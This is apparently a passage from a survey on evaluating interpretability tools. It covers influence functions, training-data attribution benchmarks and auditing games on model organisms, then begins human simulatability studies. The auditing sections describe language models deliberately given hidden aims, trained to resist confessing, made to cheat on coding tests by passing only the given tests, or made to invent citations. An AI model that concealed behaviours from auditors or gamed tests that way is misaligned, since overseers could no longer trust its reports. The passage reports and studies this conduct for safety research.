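They then tested image classifiers. For the test image with the highest loss, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and retrained without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks roughly in order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
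|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the estimates get worse as the networks get deeper. But on CIFAR-10, two of the four networks did better without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't reliably improve them. Each figure comes from one test image, and with 40 training images a weak correlation is uncertain by about 0.16 either way, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart.

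On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes without removing any photos, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one of the 1.2 million photos could easily have a smaller effect.

### Are influence functions answering another question?

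Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the finished weights, and the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the finished weights.
2. Software adds a constant to the Hessian so that it can invert it. This has the same effect as penalising any move away from the current weights.
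3. Developers usually stop training early, so retraining from the finished weights also shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the inverse of the Hessian.

The first three parts were the largest in every neural network they tried. Bae and colleagues don't regard these as errors, because they arise from asking a different question. They wrote that question down as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives the weights that minimise

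$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the finished weights, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved. The PBRF therefore measures how the finished network would change if it had to fit $z$ less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions nearly the same.

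They deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates for the test loss with each possible target. These are the results on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
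| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that the software computes something well defined. But the PBRF builds in the first three departures from retraining, so close agreement is expected and doesn't make the estimates any better at predicting what happens without an X-ray. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Bae and colleagues report that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples, and that task requires only a good list of likely candidates. A hospital that wants to know how its network would behave without the Mount Sinai images needs to predict the result of retraining. Removing that many images also makes the formula less accurate, because the straight-line error grows sharply as more examples are removed.

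The two papers also disagree about depth, which was not strongly related to the five parts in the 2022 experiments. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the cause of the fragility still unclear. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to judge estimates for groups of examples. A paper that calls its influence estimates accurate may have compared them with retraining or with the PBRF, so it helps to check which.

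### Retraining on random subsets

Deleting one example usually changes too little to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes many at once. The tester draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each perhaps half its size, and trains a network on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores $\tau_i$, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predicted and actual outputs:

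$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i,\; f(t;S_j)\Big)_{j=1,\dots,m}.$$

For example, suppose four X-rays A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. The predictions for the subsets AB, AC, BD and CD are 4, 3, −1 and −2. If the retrained networks output 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, only the last two are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

*TRAK* (2023), by Park and others, uses this score to evaluate a method that compresses gradients by random projection and averages the results over several trained networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) concludes that TRAK's linear approximation adds substantial error, but that the method still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. It can lose this ability if the gradients are compressed too much.

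Separate scores can't capture redundancy among training examples, just as they can't capture interactions among input features. If the training data contains two copies of an X-ray, removing either one may not change the output even though removing both does.

### How much of the result is luck

Two networks trained on exactly the same data can give different outputs, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. This caps the correlation that even a perfect method could reach. Let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance in the output due to the choice of subset and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset. If the tester averages $k$ runs per subset, the highest expected (Pearson) correlation is

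$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_r^2/k}}.$$

When the two variances are equal, the cap is 0.71 with one run and 0.89 with four. An LDS of 0.6 could therefore be mediocre or very good, and the tester needs repeated runs to know which. The cap is much lower for single deletions. If the typical effect of a deletion is a hundredth of the variation between runs, raising the cap to 0.71 takes 10,000 runs per deletion.

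Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that the LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, so it is practical only for fairly small language models. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a score for the added effect of the top-ranked examples that takes little compute, and checks it by full retraining on only four test samples. Other researchers plant facts during a short round of extra training (fine-tuning), or train small models with and without a chosen kind of text.

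### Influence functions against text search

The obvious comparison method for language models is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it serves the same purpose as the edge detector in tests of saliency maps. Several earlier studies found that BM25 was better than influence methods at finding the documents that state a fact.

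In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and counted how many of the ten sentences each method ranked highest came from the removed set. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), the best influence method reached 30%, while BM25, a keyword search method, reached 100%, probably because the right and wrong versions differ only in a word such as "himself". For facts, the influence methods reached at most 35% with one training corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the true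 and false sentences differed only in the answer, so BM25 mostly searched for the answer's name.

The low figures for facts don't necessarily mean the methods failed. A sentence counted as a hit only if it named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for K-FAC, an influence method, named only one part. Such sentences may still have influenced the answer, and for rarer names the filtering had removed them too. The retraining results are also uncertain. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering, but the published accuracies imply it gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute gains to the removal of competing answers, but there was only one run of each model, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

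Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with about 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 documents, and the test measured what share of those documents a method ranked at the top. A harder version added short documents that copied the question's wording but described an irrelevant function.

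| Method | Standard version | With look-alikes | Standard, after changes | With look-alikes, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | – | – |

One change concerns the loss. If the model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the usual loss has the gradient

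$$\nabla\ell_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, this gradient is a hundredth of that of an alternative loss based on log-odds. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the document it learned the fact from stands out. The other change is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in a document, so that the rest don't dilute them. This version of TRAK doesn't score single tokens, so it got only the first change. On a second task, with rules for sorting objects, the changes raised EK-FAC's score from 0.19 to only 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

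This benchmark tests whether a method finds the source of a fact, which isn't quite the same as predicting the effect of deleting a document. If 50 documents contain a fact, removing one should barely matter, so a method that scores each near zero could be right. Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds loss increased the fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is better evidence that the changes help find documents the model depends on.

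### When the words no longer match

Jiao and colleagues made word matching harder by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method found in its top 50. Activation similarity compares the model's activations on the two texts and, like BM25, does not estimate how training on a document affected the model.

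| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Activation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient similarity, scaled for length | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |

Jiao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods here. The scaled version clearly beats BM25, but on the largest model it ties with activation similarity, and the unscaled version does worse than BM25.

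Simple methods also did well at finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On the largest model, activation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.989, compared with 0.627 for the best gradient method. When the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, these scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. Wildguard, a ready-made safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

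BM25 is the sensible place to start when looking for a document that states a fact. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it took seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC took 39 hours on a graphics processor for 5,000 documents. Someone who claims that a document caused an output needs a removal test that compares removing the documents the tracing method picked with removing the same number picked by BM25 and the same number picked at random. They should also choose the tracing method in advance, since *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

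## Testing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

A saliency map or a tracing method starts from an output that somebody wants explained. An auditor often has no such output, because the model may misbehave only in situations that nobody has tried. Researchers test auditing tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking somebody else to find it, which they call an auditing game:

1. Train a model organism to have a chosen behaviour. Confirm that it shows the behaviour in the right situations and doesn't simply admit to it when asked.
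2. Give the model and one tool to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is.
3. Have a judge who does know decide whether the investigator's report names it.
4. Repeat the game with investigators who have no tool, and compare the success rates. The difference is the tool's uplift.

Marks and others ran the game with human teams in 2025. Their model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the system that rated it in training, and three of the four teams found it. This is weak evidence about any single tool, because the teams could use several. Human games are also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again. Measuring a tool's uplift takes many games. If 9 of 20 investigators succeed with a tool and 6 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is also about 15 points.

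### An AI agent as the investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One version gives Anthropic employees only positive feedback, another invents citations about AI safety, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

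Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in four models, making 56 models in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and two learned it from invented documents that describe it. All four also had further training that made them less likely to confess. In each pair, one model had a weaker form of this training and the other had a stronger form.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration. At the end of each attempt it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, some could match by luck. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the same investigator on the original Llama and counting how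 often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours.

Three of the black-box tools changed how the agent got text from the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continued a piece of plain text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Another tool gave the agent 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor.

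| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. Honesty steering uses a direction meant to make the model's answers more honest, and the other steering tool uses one computed from confessions. The remaining tools are SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words they seem to favour.

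### The kind of training mattered more than the tool

The tools' success rates differed widely between the four groups of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. The tool suits document-trained models unusually well because a model that has learned about its own behaviour from documents will probably reproduce some of their content when it continues a document.

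White-box tools helped in only one of the four groups, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

| Training material | Training against confession | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

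Across all four groups, the changes average close to zero, but honesty steering alone lowered success by 13.2 points. The other four white-box tools average about three points above the agent with no tool, which is still far below the scaffolded black-box tools. The models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. On these, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

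The ranking of tools also depends on which behaviours are tested. With no tool, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri conversations, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. A benchmark with more behaviours like deference would have ranked Petri above no tool. Making 16 attempts per model reduces the noise in that model's result, but 14 behaviours is still a small sample.

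One case study by Sheshadri and colleagues concerns a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with no tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with two of the scaffolded tools. An SAE can therefore lead an investigator to a behaviour it would otherwise miss. But the researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work. SAEs gave little benefit over the whole benchmark.

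### Why agents wasted good evidence

A tool can produce accurate clues without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tool they were given, or used it badly. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the start of the model's reply, they often used words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it handled the tool use for the agent.

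Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents without a tool did. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

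In the remaining failures, the agent drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. An SAE returned a strong clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

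A low success rate can therefore be the investigator's fault. A better agent might get more from the same SAE, and would probably also succeed more often without any tool. It helps to have a judge who knows the behaviour separately assess whether the tool's raw output contains a useful clue. If it does and the agent still fails, improving how the tool presents its output may matter more than improving its method.

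### Could the investigator have just asked?

Suppose an agent with an SAE finds that a model flatters its users. The agent might have found this by asking a few more questions, in which case it didn't need access to the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. They object that AuditBench neither limits how many questions an agent can ask nor controls what a model reveals about itself.

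The tools in AuditBench had unequal budgets. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while Petri ran 106 scenarios and the scaffolded tools wrote new prompts in response to the agent's hints. AuditBench therefore can't show whether reading activations is less informative than asking questions, because the black-box tools tested the model in more relevant situations. This doesn't matter much to an auditor who only wants to know which of these tools works best as it stands.

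For a test with a fixed budget, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. The decisions were whether to flag a request as a policy violation, whether to buy a car and whether to watch a film. Each copy follows its own planted decision tree, which uses between one and four of the ten pieces. For example, a copy might flag a request if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

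The models also differ in how they were trained to explain their decisions. One third learned to give the true reasons, one third were not trained to give reasons, and one third learned to give false reasons based on information that the planted rule ignores. Every agent saw the same ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answers.

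| Information in addition to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons works better than any white-box tool when the reasons it gives are true, but makes the predictions slightly worse when they are false. When they are false, the gradient and RelP, a related method that uses relevance propagation rules, improve accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing give no reliable improvement.

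Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the plain gradient's advantage is not large compared with the noise. But every method was tested on the same models and examples, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate intervals suggest. RelP's advantage was also larger, at about 10 points, when the agent had three examples instead of ten.

### What the gradient found and the other tools missed

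Zhong and colleagues also tested the tools' scores without an agent. For 80 of the car-buying models, they examined what determines the importance score a tool gives to a piece of information, such as the car's colour. Whether the planted rule used that information explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient's. For the logit lens and three kinds of SAE score, it explained at most 2.3%. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored. For example, they would tend to rank brand above colour whichever one the model used.

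This makes it unlikely that the agent failed to understand the SAE output. But the analysis didn't cover circuit tracing. The researchers had to cut the circuit-tracing output to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it, so the agent may well have missed something in it. They also used ready-made SAEs instead of training new ones on the altered models.

One of Pando's comparison methods raises a doubt about the gradient results. It was an ordinary program with no access to the model's internals, which generated decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes on new inputs. It scored 77.1% on the models with no reasons and 78.5% on those with false reasons, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its success shows that GPT-5.1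 wasn't getting everything it could from the ten examples, so some of RelP's uplift may come from making the examples easier to use.

RelP was clearly better than the program at identifying which information the rule used. On the models with no reasons, its F1 score was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the agent with no tool. To make accurate predictions, the agent also has to work out the thresholds. With rules that used four pieces of information, no method got far above 60%.

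### How much information five points requires

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $X$ be a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it, $D$ the ten examples, $V$ the model's stated reasons and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information about the answer the tool's output adds to the examples and stated reasons. If the output adds none, the gain is zero.

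The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. New information can improve its accuracy only by changing the probabilities it assigns to the answers, and the gain can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how large the average change can be for a given amount of new information.

To raise a predictor's accuracy by 5 percentage points, a tool must provide at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats of information. (The answer to a yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely.) Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a 50% probability, and the tool moves this to 55% or 45% equally often. The predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the tool provides almost exactly 0.005 nats, the minimum for that gain.

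But a tool can provide information without improving accuracy. If the predictor initially gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the tool moves it to 85% or 75%, the predictor still answers "yes" every time and is right 80% of the time, although the tool has provided about 0.008 nats. The limit also applies only to a perfect predictor. GPT-5.1 isn't one, so a tool could help it just by presenting the ten examples more clearly, without adding any information.

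Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results matter most, because a tool that fails on a small model with a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real one. This argument assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. Several studies have since tested whether model organisms are a fair substitute for real models, and the answer depends on how the organisms were trained.

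### Traces left by narrow training

Researchers usually make model organisms by finetuning a finished model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this can make the planted behaviour very easy to discover. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the behaviour. They subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's at each of the first five tokens, averaged the differences, and converted the result into words.

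For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". With the difference added to its activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by starting a text on how to bake a cake.

A GPT-5 agent received these clues and could also ask the model five questions. It identified at least the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the clues did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Getting the details right was harder. The agent with the clues scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the organisms, and the best agent without them did so on 1%.

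The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting. If every finetuning text is about cakes, the model can predict them better by favouring cakes in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the finetuning texts, as this explanation implies. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces.

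A tool could therefore win an auditing game by detecting the traces of finetuning, and then fail on a behaviour that a model acquired in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent reached an average grade above 2. But the mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well.

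### The same behaviour from different training

In *AuditBench*, the white-box tools did better on document-trained models, but those models may also have shown their behaviours more strongly, and stronger behaviours are easier to find with any tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. In nearly all cases, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for a reference method.

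They then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it on 61 models. The scores still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one behaviour to the next. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so the variation is unlikely to be due to chance.

Szablewski and colleagues designed one method of planting behaviours to be more realistic than the rest. They altered some of the data used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier training stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then repeated that stage instead of finetuning a finished model. Activation oracles and steering nearly always had a lower detection rate on these models than on most of the others.

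Behaviours were also hard to find in distilled models, which the researchers made by training a fresh model on a model organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models but only 16.3% for distilled ones, even though both showed it about equally often. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose original organism had learned from pairs of answers. The researchers suggest that directly trained models absorb the unnatural style of their finetuning data. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's normal answers, with the behaviour mixed in.

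Mixing in unrelated data also did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find, although the results of Minder and colleagues suggest it would. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. When the researchers replaced the finetuning examples for the submarine behaviour with newly generated ones, the logit lens and steering generally revealed less.

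These are small models with harmless behaviours, and nobody knows which training method best resembles the way a large model would acquire a dangerous one. But a tool that has succeeded only on models trained in one way may fail when the same behaviour is planted in another way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models from several training methods, matching the strength of the behaviour across the models and reporting it.

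A tester should also confirm that the model shows the planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the smaller models that come with *AuditBench*, which use Qwen3 14B instead of Llama. Only seven clearly showed their documented behaviours. The published success rates come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. But anyone who tested a tool on the smaller models without this check could wrongly fault the tool for missing a behaviour that the model barely showed.

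### When the training damages the model

Narrow training can also make a model worse at everything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking three things before using a model organism to test a tool:

- It shows the behaviour when it should and not otherwise.
- It has kept the general abilities of the original model, measured by MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and MT-Bench (a test of conversation).
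- Its written reasoning and its activations look normal on unrelated prompts.

These checks covered 80 of the *Pando* models, all from the group that learned no reasons. On MT-Bench, the models scored 85.7% of the original Gemma's result. They scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. One model wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. This affects the main comparison in *Pando*, because black-box questioning is at a disadvantage when a model can hardly write anything except "yes" or "no".

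Wang and colleagues then retrained each model on the same rule, using pairs of better and worse answers, and most of the damage disappeared. They repeated Pando's test with nine tools and checked whether changes in each tool's accuracy were related to changes in the model's quality measures. For the logit lens, changes in these measures explained an additional 25% of the variation in its accuracy change ($\Delta R^2 = 0.25$). It improved most on the models whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores had recovered most. The p-value was far below 0.001, so the result is unlikely to be luck, even with nine tools tested.

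Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model did on MMLU, the more clearly the logit lens showed its planted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.90, but the models share three behaviours and a few training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger. Wang and colleagues also point out that these are only correlations. A training method could affect both a model's MMLU score and how clearly the logit lens shows its planted behaviour, without either causing the other.

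Unrealistic training can therefore bias a test in either direction. The traces that Minder and colleagues found make a tool look better than it is, while damage to the model may make the logit lens look worse. This weakens the argument that a tool which fails on *Pando* would also fail on a real model. It doesn't overturn *Pando*'s result for the logit lens, because the regression explains where the tool improved, not whether it now beats the ten examples alone.

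Auditing tools sometimes work less well on more capable models. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating younger patients more aggressively and giving Asian patients lower doses. They audited 163 versions of it. Among the models with the racial bias, a variant of the logit lens produced clearer clues for those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, the clues were weaker for models that were better at conversation (−0.40). All three white-box tools in this experiment helped to uncover the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to identify.

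Among these medical models, an investigator with no white-box tool tended to score higher on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). An auditor should therefore read the reasoning before turning to the activations, although the tests with hints showed that the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

The studies conflict on whether to mix in unrelated conversations. Wang and colleagues found that doing so made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. For instance, one set of conversations was full of bullet points, and the medical models began to reason in bullet points too. Wang and colleagues' models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so it could do little good. It seems best to measure the traces first and mix in other text only if there are some. They also recommend shrinking the changes that finetuning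 made to the weights. In one of the age-bias models, shrinking them by 20% left the planted behaviour as frequent as before, but larger reductions eventually weakened it.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Real models also have odd behaviours that nobody planted, and researchers can test tools on these. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that searches a model's replies for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, when asked to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names were a cause.

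They used thousands of such experiments to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs. An agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. The agent could consult one tool up to five times. None of the tools made it more accurate than an agent that saw only the conversation. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

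The tools influenced the agent's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled the agent or failed to identify what was relevant. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For the claims that turned out to be true, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

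This task differs from an auditing game because the agent already knows what the behaviour is and only has to predict what affects it. The tools might still help somebody notice a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, since an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Even so, the tools they did test had helped in earlier games with finetuned models, and their failure here is a good reason not to assume that such success carries over.

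Kane and colleagues tested a different kind of tool on both planted and natural behaviours. They finetuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to start showing it openly. They first tried this on five model organisms, each with a matching control model that lacked the planted behaviour. The finetuning method distinguished the organisms from the controls where ten prompting methods failed, although for one behaviour it needed more of the weights.

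The test of a naturally occurring behaviour used Qwen3.6 35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. An earlier search through many prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Finetuning 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and none for the other two behaviours.

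That agrees with the search, but false claims about code might simply be easier to learn than angry outbursts. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, reached its full level of distress with 15–25% of the weights, while two models without that tendency did not. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor can't use it to discover a behaviour nobody has thought of.

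## Testing whether explanations help people

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. To find out whether it does, a tester has to give people a task and compare how well they do with and without the explanation. Few researchers do this, but several of the existing studies are good examples to follow.

### Predicting what the model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an edited version. An explanation's score is the difference it makes:

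$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}.$$

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided two mistakes that can make people's accuracy at predicting a model's output meaningless. The first is showing people LIME explanations of the test cases, which include the model's predicted probability and so reveal the answer. In their forward test, they therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. The second mistake is using a model that is nearly always right. If it is right 90% of the time, people can score 90% by always giving the true label, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half.

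The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

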